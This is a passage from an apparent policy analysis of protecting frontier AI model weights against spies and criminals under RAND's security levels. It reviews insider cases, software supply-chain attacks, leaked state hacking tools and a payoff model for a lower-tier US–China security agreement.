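| Google, 2022–2023 | Linwei Ding, a software engineer, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of secrets about AI computing systems to a personal account | No publicly known recruiter; Ding had secret ties to two Chinese technology companies | In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft |
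| North Korean IT workers, 2020–2023 | Remote jobs at more than 300 US companies, obtained with stolen identities | The North Korean government, mainly to earn money | In July 2025, a US court sentenced an American who had helped them to eight and a half years in prison |
| Coinbase, disclosed in 2025 | Support workers outside the United States who could see customer records | Criminals, who paid the workers and then demanded $20 million from the company | Coinbase dismissed the workers, refused to pay and estimated its costs at $180 million to $400 million |
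| xAI, 2025 | An engineer allegedly copied confidential material about the Grok model before leaving to join OpenAI | No state or criminal group alleged | xAI sued, and a judge temporarily barred the engineer from generative AI work for competitors |
| OpenAI, 2026 | An engineer allegedly hid a recorder in a room where executives met | Not established; prosecutors disclosed contacts with a Saudi royal | The FBI arrested the engineer in October, and a court ordered detention |

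The bribe offered to the Tesla employee equalled the largest budget RAND allows for an entire OC3 operation, such as a criminal gang's. An OC4 operation could afford several bribes of that size. The attempt failed because the employee reported it, and reporting would have worked equally well against a foreign intelligence service.

Coinbase's bribed workers held ordinary support jobs. The company told US regulators that in the months before the ransom demand, its monitoring had caught staff looking at records without a business reason. It had dismissed them, but the criminals already had data on nearly 70,000 customers. An AI lab with similar monitoring could identify the thief and still lose the model, unless its interfaces prevented any one person from copying the weights.

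Ding's case shows how late a lab may learn about a theft and its sponsor. According to the indictment, the uploads began in May 2022 and Google didn't discover them until the end of 2023. Prosecutors convinced the jury that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government, but no account made public at the trial described an intelligence officer recruiting Ding and directing the theft. An ambitious employee can serve a state's interests even if the state never approaches them.

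RAND lists Hanjuan Jin, a Motorola software engineer who stole trade secrets and tried to fly to China, as an example of candidate placement. In 2012 the trial judge convicted Jin of stealing trade secrets, which led to a four-year sentence, but acquitted Jin of economic espionage because prosecutors had not proved an intention to benefit the Chinese government. A lab's security staff have to decide what to do about an employee long before any trial, and with much less evidence.

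A criminal group could copy much of the North Korean scheme, which complicates RAND's view that placing candidates is a method for states. The workers were part of a state operation, but they relied on stolen identities and on Americans who kept company laptops running at home. A criminal group probably could not train someone to pass interviews for a senior research post, but it might get someone into a less demanding job that gives it some initial access. The careful identity checks that would stop such applicants belong in a lower security tier, and would also stop North Korea's workers.

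### What states can still do at SL3

A well-resourced intelligence service can prepare recruits before they have anything to hide. RAND notes that it doesn't have to train them for a particular company, since many employers select staff in similar ways. The service could therefore use agents it prepared years before it chose the lab as a target. Screening staff every six months is meant to detect signs that someone has become a risk, but a person who joined as an agent may show no change.

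States also have stronger ways to threaten people. Even a minor criminal can find an employee's home and threaten violence, so less capable attackers can use extortion too. But a government can also imprison relatives who live under its control, and the employee can't protect them by going to the local police. RAND cites accusations that Russia forced Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their families, and reports that China has intimidated exiles on an unparalleled scale.

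Professional cover lets a recruiter present an approach as a business deal or an academic invitation and meet researchers at conferences without arousing suspicion. A researcher may talk with the recruiter for months before anyone asks for something forbidden. Criminals can invent a company, but a state can supply a real one with a history and staff.

These advantages would let some recruited spies get past SL3 protections, and probably those of the higher levels too. Ana Montes spied for Cuba from inside US intelligence for well over a decade, and the FBI called Robert Hanssen, one of its own agents, the most damaging spy in its history. Both had passed government vetting for secret work, which is stricter than the checks RAND lists for SL3.

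### How much access a spy service would lose

How much the lower tier would hinder a spy service depends on what the service wants a recruited employee to do. If it wants the weights, the lower tier would take away most of the value of a single recruit. The service would have to recruit several people, find one of the few who can authorise copies, or combine a recruit with technical methods that a gang lacks. An OC5 operation could attempt this. Routine operations would often fail, even though SL3 is not meant to stop them.

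Limiting outgoing data would hinder a spy service much less if it wanted to know how a lab builds its models than if it wanted the weights. A researcher can explain a training technique in conversation, which no such limit would prevent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that the people they consulted considered human intelligence threats highly feasible at every level of attacker. Their level 3 for protecting know-how includes an insider-threat programme and formal classification of data. They expect measures such as government-standard vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication only at levels 4 and 5. A security floor that covered only the weights would require none of these measures.

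The lower tier of security would least affect an intelligence service that only wants warning of a breakthrough, because an executive's assistant could provide that warning without access to the systems that hold the weights. This tier would therefore preserve much of the human spying that supporters of deterrence consider useful, while obstructing spying that lets a rival catch up by theft.

A laggard state might think this a bad deal, since it gains most from the weights. Suppose half of its thefts depend on a recruited employee and the lower tier prevents four out of five of those. Its thefts would fall from 0.50 to 0.30 a year. The laggard in the earlier example would refuse to sign at 0.18, so it would still sign here. If all its thefts depended on employees, they would fall to 0.10 a year and it would refuse.

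Strict insider controls would probably hinder Chinese spying more than American spying. American labs employ many researchers with relatives in China, while Chinese labs employ few with relatives in the United States. Most of these researchers are no threat to anyone, but the difference gives Chinese intelligence more people to approach or coerce. If China is also behind in AI, losing this access would hurt it more, and Chinese negotiators would have reason to resist the controls even though they are among the best protections against criminals.

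## Can suppliers be secured against criminals alone?

Stricter staff vetting protects only the lab that does it, whereas a supplier that repairs a flaw protects all its customers, including the rival state's labs and ministries. Governments that want to shut out criminals while preserving their own spying may therefore find suppliers harder to deal with than employees.

### What a lab depends on

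RAND's examples of what an attacker could tamper with range from chips and operating systems to printers, chat programs and the wiring in the walls. A lab's main dependencies are:

- open-source code, which volunteers and companies publish for anyone to use, and which often makes up much of an organisation's software
- cloud providers, which run many of the data centres where labs train and operate models
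- contractors, who label training data, configure servers or handle security alerts
- chips, especially the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of the calculations, and the software built into them
- network equipment, which carries data between machines and out of the building
- building systems, such as cooling, locks and cameras

Even a heating and ventilation supplier can give criminals access to a company's network. In 2013, criminals used one to reach the network of the American retailer Target, and exposed the data of 110 million customers.

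American and Chinese labs share many of these dependencies. Both use Linux and PyTorch, a free toolkit, originally from Meta, for building AI models. In December 2022, an attacker replaced one component of PyTorch's test version with a malicious copy. The copy extracted sensitive data from machines that installed it, and it would have worked in either country.

RAND considers AI software less secure than most software, because developers build it quickly and it relies on many other packages. RAND cites Ray, a tool used by many leading AI companies, whose flaws let attackers tamper with models, reach sensitive data and steal computing power.

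### What each level asks of suppliers

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | An inventory of everything installed; as little outside code as possible near the weights | Only approved programs may run; proof of how suppliers built them | Only software built in-house or recommended by an extremely reliable source |
| Hardware | Reputable, independent suppliers with no allegations of espionage | Audits of the code inside all devices | Outside hardware only if a highly reliable source continuously vets and recommends it |
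| Companies with access to sensitive material | Security comparable to the lab's own; no outside service may reach the weights | Vetting of investors as well | No major addition |
| Cloud services | A network reserved for sensitive data, on machines not shared with other customers | Physically separate equipment, in at least its own room | A completely isolated network or specialised tamper-proof devices |

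An inventory shows a lab where it uses a component that has just turned out to be dangerous, but it can't reveal a flaw that nobody knows about. Log4j, a free program that records what other software does, had a serious flaw for nearly a decade before the flaw became public in 2021. RAND reported in 2024 that 11 percent of collections of Java code were still vulnerable.

The SL3 rule that suppliers should be as secure as the lab is much more demanding. A large cloud company might meet it, but two volunteers who maintain a program in their spare time could not. The lab would have to review the program, pay someone to secure it, or stop using it. Any security improvement to the shared version would also protect its other users.

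At SL4, RAND wants suppliers to meet level 3 of SLSA, a standard for showing that a finished program came from the stated source code through a protected process. This could expose an intruder who altered a program while the supplier was building it, but not a supplier that wrote malicious code. The lab would have to check the program's dependencies separately.

RAND says the gap in hardware auditing is particularly large for network cards and GPUs. It also doubts that popular machine-learning tools would pass a strict SL4 review, or that standard cloud services could provide the required isolation. For SL5, it suggests that the national security community give labs a short list of trusted providers, but a Chinese lab could hardly accept one from American intelligence.

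### Four attacks through suppliers

| Case | Who was behind it | How long it went unnoticed | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020: infected updates to network-management software | Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to the US government | About nine months after the first infected update | About 18,000 customers received an infected update; the attackers broke further into nine US agencies and about 100 companies |
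| XZ Utils, 2024: a hidden entrance in a free compression tool for Linux | Unknown; many researchers suspect a state | About five weeks after release, following more than two years of preparation | Mainly test versions of Linux; no confirmed victims |
| LiteLLM, March 2026: infected versions of a tool that connects programs to AI models | TeamPCP, a criminal group | About 40 minutes | Nearly 47,000 downloads |
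| Axios, March 2026: infected versions of a free library for web requests, unrelated to the news outlet | A North Korea-linked group seeking money | About three hours | OpenAI and an unknown number of others; the main version normally has over 100 million downloads a week |

The SolarWinds attackers chose to break into only a small fraction of the customers they could have reached, and RAND lists Microsoft, Intel and Cisco among the companies affected. The attacker who put a backdoor in the XZ software tool spent years earning its maintainer's trust. A Microsoft engineer discovered the backdoor after noticing that logins took half a second too long.

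The LiteLLM attack shows how attackers can use one compromised supplier to reach another. According to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026), the attackers, TeamPCP, first compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers installed automatically. VentureBeat reports that the attack then led to the theft of four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The security firm CloudSEK estimated that the attack exposed 2,500 organisations, possibly including Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business, but said this needed independent verification.

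Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, who work on threat intelligence at Google, attribute the Axios attack to the North Korea-linked group. OpenAI reported in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) that an automated process downloaded the infected library while preparing the company's Mac applications. The process had access to a certificate that proves those applications are genuine. OpenAI concluded that the attackers probably had not obtained the certificate, but replaced it anyway.

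Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) disclosed another case, in which an infected library reached two employees' devices and the attackers stole a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories. OpenAI found no evidence in either case that attackers had obtained customer data or intellectual property. Neither attack is known to have come near model weights, but both got inside a frontier lab without targeting it specifically.

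The attackers don't appear to have needed a state's resources. *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) describes how TeamPCP used credentials stolen from one software developer to infect tools used by others, then stole those users' credentials and repeated the process. In August, Australian police charged two men, aged 21 and 23, as alleged principal members (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*), though the charges remain unproven. Police estimate that the group potentially compromised more than 1,000 organisations and stole more than 500,000 credentials (iTnews, *Two Aussies alleged to be "principal participants" of TeamPCP hacking group*).

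### A check that criminals fail and spies pass

OpenAI's automated process was set to accept new versions of Axios immediately. After the attack, the company began requiring new packages to reach a minimum age before its systems installed them. The two devices infected in May had not yet received that setting.

Waiting three days before installing software updates would have kept out the infected versions of LiteLLM and Axios, because other people discovered them within hours. It would not have stopped SolarWinds' infected updates, which circulated for months, or the infected version of XZ, which remained available for five weeks. Waiting therefore works well against criminals who infect thousands of victims at once but poorly against a spy service that can stay hidden. That makes it close to ideal for governments that want to protect labs only against criminals and terrorists.

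The distinction is less reliable than it appears from these cases, because a gang that wanted only one lab's model could also attack quietly. Waiting to install a new version is also risky when it fixes a dangerous flaw, and SL3 calls for critical security updates within two days on employees' devices and seven days on production systems. Labs would need to install urgent fixes early, after checking that they were genuine.

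A waiting period also can't help with a supplier's older mistakes. In October 2026, an unidentified attacker compromised LiteLLM again, using a key that the company had accidentally published in May. The company had removed the file containing the key but had not cancelled the key itself. The infected version was available for about two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). The attacker soon began testing which AI models could be used through stolen cloud accounts. An SL3 review of LiteLLM's own security might have found the uncancelled key before the attacker did.

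North Korean hackers are hard to classify as either criminals or spies, because they work for a state but their methods and motives can resemble a gang's. Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*, reports that Amazon linked them to a surge in attacks through open-source software. The United States and China would both benefit from stopping them, so the overlap is more a problem for defining a non-state attacker than for the agreement's purpose.

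### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Most software flaws are accidents, and the interests of spies and defenders conflict more directly over these flaws. Suppose a free file-compression program runs at three American labs, two Chinese labs, a hospital chain and several foreign ministries. An American intelligence agency finds a flaw in the program that nobody else has noticed, and uses it to enter one of the Chinese labs and two of the ministries.

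The US government has a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to disclose such a flaw or keep it for spying. Disclosure would protect the American labs but end the agency's access. In this example, the government keeps the flaw secret.

Suppose an American lab then finds the flaw while reviewing outside code for SL3. It tells the program's maintainers, who publish a repaired version. The other labs check their inventories and update their production systems within seven days. The agency can no longer use the flaw to enter the Chinese lab, or the ministries once they update. It may keep some access if it has already installed other ways into these networks, but it can't use the flaw against new targets that have the repaired version.

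The result could differ for a while if a Chinese lab found the flaw. RAND notes that Chinese law requires zero-days to be reported to the state before the affected company is told, and cites reports that the state uses them for hacking. Chinese intelligence might therefore use the flaw against the American labs until the maintainers learned of it and released a fix. A joint effort to find flaws could temporarily give one side new hacking tools while taking them from the other.

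If the lower-tier checks miss the flaw, the agency keeps its access, because the inventory lists the program but nothing marks it as dangerous. The agency might then be able to read research plans, but SL3's limits on copying could still stop it from taking the weights.

A criminal group might find the same flaw. If it uses the flaw to attack the hospital chain and demand a ransom, investigators will probably examine how it got in. Once they identify the flaw, the maintainers will fix it and the agency will no longer be able to use it. Until then, the gang can attack labs in both countries. By keeping the flaw secret, the American government has left its own labs exposed to the criminals it promised to help stop. If the agency sees the gang using the flaw, it has a strong reason to disclose it immediately, since the flaw will probably be fixed soon anyway.

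The first lab could instead repair only its own copy and tell nobody. The agency would keep its access elsewhere, but so would any criminal who found the flaw. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked better sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports as the second most important of all their proposals. As labs share more of what they find, they become better protected from criminals, and both countries' spies lose more access.

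That loss can be roughly estimated from RAND's finding that a median of five years passes before an outsider finds a zero-day that an exploit developer has discovered. If the chance of discovery is the same every year, it is about 13 percent, so a service that holds ten such flaws would expect to lose one or two a year. If labs' extra searching halved the median, the yearly chance would rise to about 24 percent, and the service would lose two or three. That would hamper spying through software but not end it, especially if the service kept finding new flaws.

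### Supplier routes that only states have

A government can also use a supplier without relying on an accidental flaw, by ordering a company under its jurisdiction to cooperate and keep quiet, or by making a secret agreement with it. A gang might bribe one of a supplier's employees, but it can't legally compel the whole company to help. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and a 2008 American law gave the government the power to order communications providers to help collect foreigners' messages.

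A government can own the supplier. The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and used its weakened products to read the encrypted messages of dozens of countries for decades. Governments can also intercept equipment on its way to a buyer. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe American intelligence staff opening shipments of network equipment, adding surveillance tools and sending the equipment on.

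SL3 would leave many of these routes open. A supplier can have an excellent reputation and still be obeying a secret order. SL3 requires labs to compare important software with a trusted original, but the comparison won't help if the original was already altered. Only the stricter rules at SL4 and SL5 address that problem.

SL3's recommendation that labs avoid suppliers accused of espionage or of undermining security could close more of these routes than governments intend. American labs could apply it to Huawei, and Chinese labs to American network companies whose equipment the Snowden documents describe. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied there were any. If an accusation is enough to disqualify a supplier, SL3 will push both countries' labs towards domestic equipment.

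### Which state would keep more access

American companies design most of the chips used for frontier AI and run the largest clouds outside China, so the US government has more of the important suppliers to approach than China's does. That advantage is limited. Chinese labs have relied heavily on Nvidia chips, but they mostly use them in data centres run by Chinese companies, which Washington can't compel. Washington could reach these labs through an American cloud only when they rent computing power from one. TSMC, which manufactures most of the advanced chips, is in Taiwan, and neither government can ordinarily give it orders.

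Secretly altering a chip would also be a poor way to steal a model. The chip might reveal an encryption key or allow sabotage, but a thief would still have to move a very large weight file out of the building. If the alteration became public, the manufacturer could lose customers around the world. An American agency might accept that risk in wartime or for a top-priority operation, but it would be unlikely to do so for routine spying.

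China has fewer suppliers with direct control over American models, since American frontier labs don't generally use Chinese chips or clouds. But Chinese factories make many server parts, power systems and the optical devices that connect AI chips. RAND cites experts who consider low-tech infrastructure rife with vulnerabilities, so these parts could give Chinese intelligence a starting point for an attack, though usually with less control than a processor or cloud service would give.

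The lower tier would therefore probably preserve more access through suppliers for the United States than for China. China would depend more on recruiting employees and exploiting flaws in shared software, both of which SL3 makes harder. The American advantage would shrink as Chinese labs replaced Nvidia's chips with Huawei's.

Supplier measures could therefore lead a lagging China to refuse to sign. In the earlier example with invented numbers, insider controls left the laggard with 0.30 thefts a year, and it would refuse to sign below 0.18. Suppose 0.20 of those 0.30 thefts depend on flaws in shared components. If supplier measures prevent half of these, the laggard is left with 0.20 thefts a year and still signs, but if they prevent three-quarters, it is left with 0.15 and refuses.

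## Can a state steal weights without helping criminals get them?

SL3 may leave a rival's spies enough access that the rival is willing to sign the agreement. But the agreement keeps models from terrorists only if each spy service also secures the weights it steals. No state is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights, so there is no record of how well one would guard them. The closest evidence comes from hacking tools, which states also keep secret and anyone with a copy can use.

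### Hacking tools that got out

The National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, built an exploit called EternalBlue, a program that takes advantage of a flaw in Microsoft Windows. It reportedly had the exploit for years before the public learned of the flaw. A mysterious group called the Shadow Brokers then obtained several NSA tools and published them online, as Fortune (2017) reported.

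In May 2017, hackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked a computer's files and demanded $300 in Bitcoin to unlock them. It infected over 200,000 computers in 150 countries within a day, according to The Open University's *What was the attack?* British hospitals had to cancel appointments and operations.

State hackers, however, did the most damage with EternalBlue. CCDCOE's *WannaCry (2017)*, an entry in a NATO-accredited centre's collection of cyber cases, notes that the United States, Britain and three other governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry. A second destructive attack, NotPetya, used the same exploit that June. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Cybercrime* (2025), a report on the overlap between states and criminals, attributes NotPetya to Russian military intelligence. Ordinary criminals also used EternalBlue, for example to mine cryptocurrency on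 other people's computers, and once it was online nobody could keep it from terrorists.

Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, published days after WannaCry, complained that governments' exploits had "repeatedly" leaked and caused widespread damage. Microsoft had released a patch in March for the flaw that EternalBlue exploited, reportedly after the NSA warned it, and computers with the patch were safe from EternalBlue. No similar patch can protect the world from a leaked model.

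A more recent tool reached at least three users in a year. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 iPhone exploits. In February 2025, Google's researchers captured parts of it from a customer of a commercial surveillance company. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group was using it against Ukrainians. By the end of the year, a group in China was using it to steal cryptocurrency from visitors to fake finance websites. Google doesn't know how the kit changed hands, but suspects a market in second-hand exploits. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security firm iVerify saw similarities between the kit and earlier tools from hackers affiliated with the US government. Those similarities don't establish who built the kit or who lost it.

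Coruna was already ageing when the cryptocurrency thieves got it. It worked only on iPhone software released up to December 2023, so updated phones were safe from it. Owners may be more willing to sell a tool once it has lost most of its value to them. If stolen models spread the same way, criminals would tend to get them late, perhaps after open-weight models had become just as capable.

### An executive with a portable hard drive

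The best-documented leak on the public record began at a private company. Peter Williams was general manager of Trenchant, which makes exploits for the US government and select allies. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* (2025) states that Williams stole at least eight exploit components between 2022 and 2025 and sold them to a Russian broker, which advertises that it resells exploits to various customers, including the Russian government. A judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison in February 2026, according to the department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, which values the sales at up to $4 million.

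Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection. Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) reports, based on court documents, that Williams copied the code onto a portable hard drive. When the company learned of a leak in October 2024, it put Williams in charge of the investigation. A terabyte of weights would also fit on a portable drive, so a spy service that kept a stolen model on an isolated network would still have to stop people with access from copying it.

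The Russian broker, Operation Zero, probably passed the stolen tools on. Williams admitted recognising that a broker in South Korea was using code he had written and sold, and he sold the Russians at least one more tool afterwards. The US Treasury has since said that Operation Zero sold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user", MeriTalk reports. It's not publicly known whether that user was a government, a company or a gang.

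A gang could have afforded some of the exploits. Williams agreed to sell the first for about $240,000 and a later one for $2 million, while RAND gives an OC3 operation a budget of up to $1 million. According to a later Zero Day article, Williams's lawyer argued that prosecutors had no evidence that Williams knew or intended that the broker would resell the tools to foreign governments. Williams's knowledge and intent mattered for the sentence but didn't affect who could buy the tools.

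### Hackers with more than one employer

Intelligence services also share people and suppliers with criminals. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes states that buy from criminals, hire them, or let their own hackers commit crimes on the side. Buying is the least worrying of these for stolen weights, because the criminals receive money but not the state's secrets. Russian military intelligence, for example, uses criminals' malicious software because it is cheap, easy to replace and hard to trace to the government.

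The risk is greater when a state's hackers also work for themselves. Google thinks that APT41, a Chinese hacking group, is most likely a contractor for the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. The group has also attacked video game companies for profit, and the US Secret Service has linked it to the theft of millions of dollars in COVID relief. The FBI and two other US agencies say that a group in Iran stole data for the government and also helped ransomware gangs get into its victims' networks for a share of the profits. The agencies thought Iran's government had probably not approved the ransomware work, and Google could not independently confirm the arrangement. Hackers like these could deliver a model to their government and sell a copy privately.

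Leaked files from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, show that such a company can run much like an ordinary business. In February 2024, an unknown person posted hundreds of its contracts, sales documents and staff chats online. The files described work against foreign governments for Chinese police, intelligence and military customers, and in the chats employees complained about their pay. In March 2025, US prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers. The prosecutors alleged that i-Soon billed customers $10,000 to $75,000 for each email account it broke into, and that it sometimes stole data first and looked for a government buyer afterwards. According to the prosecutors, when the government didn't want stolen data, Chinese contract hackers also sold it to other customers.

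A government would want frontier weights, so a contractor that stole them would not have to look for another buyer. But the contractor could still keep a copy, and an underpaid employee could take one. Regardless of how the criminal charges turn out, a company that the Chinese state used for secret work failed to protect its own files.

North Korea's hackers steal money for the state. Google cites a United Nations estimate that they took about $3 billion in cryptocurrency between 2017 and 2023. In February 2025, the FBI blamed them for stealing about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* (2018) accuses the team behind WannaCry of also stealing $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. North Korean IT workers have threatened to publish or sell former employers'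 confidential data. If North Korea stole a frontier model, it might well demand a ransom for it or sell it.

In the earlier example with invented numbers, a North Korean theft would therefore count among the non-state thefts, *q*, even though a government carried it out. SL3 might not stop it. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends around $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, which would fund at least 40 operations at the top OC4 budget.

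### Telling a spy from a thief

A lower-tier agreement treats theft by a state very differently from theft by a gang, but the victim often can't tell which has happened. Investigators can see an intruder's tools and actions, but they usually can't tell who paid for the intrusion.

A lab that finds password-stealing software on an employee's laptop might correctly conclude that a criminal put it there, but miss that an intelligence service has since bought the password. Google found a probable case in 2021, when hackers it links to Russia's foreign intelligence service got into European organisations with login details that a criminal campaign had probably collected.

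States also disguise their work as crime. Google saw a Chinese espionage group leave a ransom note that largely copied a known gang's, possibly to hide its spying. NotPetya looked like ransomware but was built to destroy data. States and criminals can be hard to tell apart even without a disguise. A group that Google calls CIGAR committed crimes for money from at least 2019, then began spying on Ukraine's government in late 2022. It has used several zero-days, which is unusual for criminals, and Google still can't say exactly how it is connected to the Russian state.

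Identifying who carried out a cyberattack can take months, even when several governments investigate. The United States publicly blamed North Korea for WannaCry in December 2017, seven months after the attack. A lab that had just lost its weights could not wait that long to learn who had them. The agreement was designed to tolerate theft by Chinese intelligence, but if a gang had the weights, they might be online within days, and both governments would need to prepare for their misuse.

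The lab would have to assume the worse case. China could calm the situation by admitting that its spies had the copy and were guarding it, but it would then be confessing to stealing something valuable. If China denied the theft, American officials might spend months preparing for a terrorist attack with a model that terrorists didn't have. They might also conclude that the SL3 measures had failed when they had worked as intended. After a few such episodes, a government could lose confidence in the agreement even if no criminal had stolen a model.

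### Where a stolen copy would run

There is no known case to examine, so we can only reason about what a state would do with stolen weights. A spy service could put the weights on a few isolated machines and let a small team study them. This would be safest, but it would give up much of the theft's value.

The laggard in the earlier example gains 30 from each theft because it catches up with the leader. To catch up, it has to let its AI developers, armed forces or hackers use the model. It could keep the weights in one place and let them send questions through a restricted interface, as labs do with their own staff. But developers who wanted to train the model further would need the weights themselves, and hackers might want a copy to run on their own machines. Each extra copy would need its own guards, vetted staff and secure equipment.

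Once a state has stolen the weights, criminals could steal them from either the lab or whoever holds the copy. Suppose the lab has a 2 percent chance each year of losing the weights to criminals, and the holder of the copy has a 10 percent chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.98 × 0.90, or 11.8 percent. If the lab halves its own risk to 1 percent, the total falls only to 10.9 percent. The risk now depends mostly on how well the holder protects the copy, and the lab may not know that its weights were stolen.

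A lower-tier agreement would reduce this danger if the stolen copy went to another frontier lab, because that lab would also have to meet SL3. A minimum standard written only for labs would not cover an intelligence agency, an army or a contractor like i-Soon. Each government could apply the same rules to these organizations, but it could not easily let the other check how it guarded files it denied having.

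Past leaks suggest that anyone besides the developer who holds an AI model's weights deserves attention as a possible source of leaks. Both leaks that RAND mentions seem to have started with outsiders to whom the developer had given access. Meta shared its 2023 model with approved researchers, and somebody put the weights online about a week later. Mistral's chief executive blamed the other leak on an employee of an early customer. A spy service would be far more careful with stolen weights than a university or an ordinary business, but a state that wanted its whole AI industry to benefit from the theft would have to trust such organisations with them.

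### How much leakage the bargain can bear

The earlier example can include these leaks. Let *r* be the probability that a state's theft eventually puts the model in the hands of a non-state group. Each state steals *s* models a year from the other, so there are 2*s* state thefts and 2*sr* leaks. Each leak costs both states 100, which reduces both payoffs by 200*sr*. With the earlier values of *q* and *s*, the laggard's payoffs are:

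| *r* | No agreement: 2.5 − 100*r* | Both at the lower tier: 9.25 − 90*r* | Both at the upper tier: 0.25 − 10*r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 9.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 1.5 | 8.35 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | −2.5 | 4.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.10 | −7.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 0.20 | −17.5 | −8.75 | −1.75 |

The laggard prefers the lower tier to the upper one when 9.25 − 90*r* is greater than 0.25 − 10*r*, or when *r* is below about 0.11. If more than about one theft in nine leads to a leak, the laggard prefers the upper tier, even though it would have to give up most of its spying. The leader prefers the upper tier whatever the value of *r*, so both states prefer it above this threshold.

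A much smaller risk is enough to make the laggard prefer an upper-tier agreement to no agreement. It does so once *r* is above 0.025, but would not if stolen models never leaked. The leader could then refuse to discuss the lower tier and still hope for a deal, if SL5 was practical and both sides believed the estimate of *r*.

The threshold depends on how much harm a leak does. If the harm to each state is 200 instead of 100, the threshold falls to 0.05. If the harm is only 50, because open-weight models already offer some of the stolen model's capabilities, the threshold rises to about 0.24. In both cases, the harm from models that non-state groups steal directly changes in the same way.

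The laggard's choice also depends on whether both states keep stealing. The leader gains only 5 from robbing the laggard, so when *r* is above 0.05 the expected loss from a leak exceeds that gain, and a leader that cared only about these payoffs would stop. The laggard would then have only its own thefts to worry about, and would prefer the lower tier until *r* reached about 0.28. The 0.11 threshold therefore applies to two spy services that keep stealing out of habit, for reasons outside the example, or because they think their stolen copies are safer than they are.

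### What is known about *r*

Defenders of the lower tier can reply that states guard their most valuable secrets well. No terrorist group is known to have obtained a nuclear weapon from a state, and American and German intelligence hid their ownership of Crypto AG for decades. A state that spent hundreds of millions of dollars stealing a model would lose its advantage if the model spread, and might become a target of whoever received it.

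Weights are also easier to keep private than exploits in one important respect, because a model can stay in a guarded building while its owner uses only the answers. An exploit has to reach the victim's computer to be useful, and the victim may capture it there. However, running a frontier model for many users takes far more equipment and staff than storing an exploit.

The known leaks show that even leading intelligence services lose secrets they badly want to keep. Besides EternalBlue, RAND cites a 2017 leak about the CIA's exploits for phones, computers, routers and web browsers, and an NSA exploit that Chinese hackers had used for at least four years before anyone discovered it. But *r* is a proportion, and nobody outside the agencies knows whether these few leaks came from a store of fifty exploits or five thousand.

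RAND found that a zero-day stays unknown to outsiders for a median of five years. This somewhat supports the defenders, since it suggests that such secrets often last. But the finding mostly concerns flaws that somebody else finds independently. Nobody can find a copy of a model's weights that way, so the figure doesn't give a value for *r*.

Timing probably favours the defenders more. Open-weight models have recently been months behind the frontier, while several of the known exploits stayed with their owners for years. A stolen model that leaks after three years may give terrorists nothing they can't already download. If only leaks in the first year do serious harm, a service with a 2 percent yearly chance of losing its copy has an *r* of about 0.02, well below the threshold. If it also gives copies to two contractors, each with a 10 percent yearly chance of losing theirs, *r* rises to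 about 0.21. These numbers are invented too, but they suggest that *r* depends more on how widely a spy service shares what it steals than on how good its own security is.

Even if governments published all their thefts, experience would settle the question slowly. If *r* were at the threshold, ten stolen models would all stay safe about 30 percent of the time, and it would take 26 thefts for the chance of no leaks to fall below 5 percent. Governments are unlikely to publish any of their thefts. A government that steals models knows the most about how well it guards them, but it also has the most reason to exaggerate its security.

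## How long will criminals stay weaker than states?

Even if spy services never lost a stolen model, criminals might learn to break into labs on their own. RAND's experts judged what a crime syndicate could do in 2024, and AI models have since become able to do much of a hacker's work. Negotiators would have to decide whether their security floor refers to the syndicates of 2024 or to those of the year an inspector visits.

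### A fixed list or a fixed attacker

Two governments could write an SL3 floor as a list of measures, such as two-person approval and prompt security updates, or as a rule that every lab must be able to stop any crime syndicate. Both versions would require roughly the same defences on the day the governments signed.

The two versions would then require increasingly different defences. An inspector can check a list easily, but the list protects less each year as attackers learn to get past it. A standard defined by the attackers it must stop, like Anthropic's ASL-3, keeps its purpose, but labs have to keep adding defences to meet it, and the inspector has to know what syndicates can currently do.

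If AI raised a syndicate's chance of success on one of the eight state-only vectors from under 20 percent to 30 percent, then under RAND's scoring the syndicate's score would rise from 1 to 2, and the defence against that vector would move down into SL3. An OC3 team could then do more within the same limits on its size and budget.

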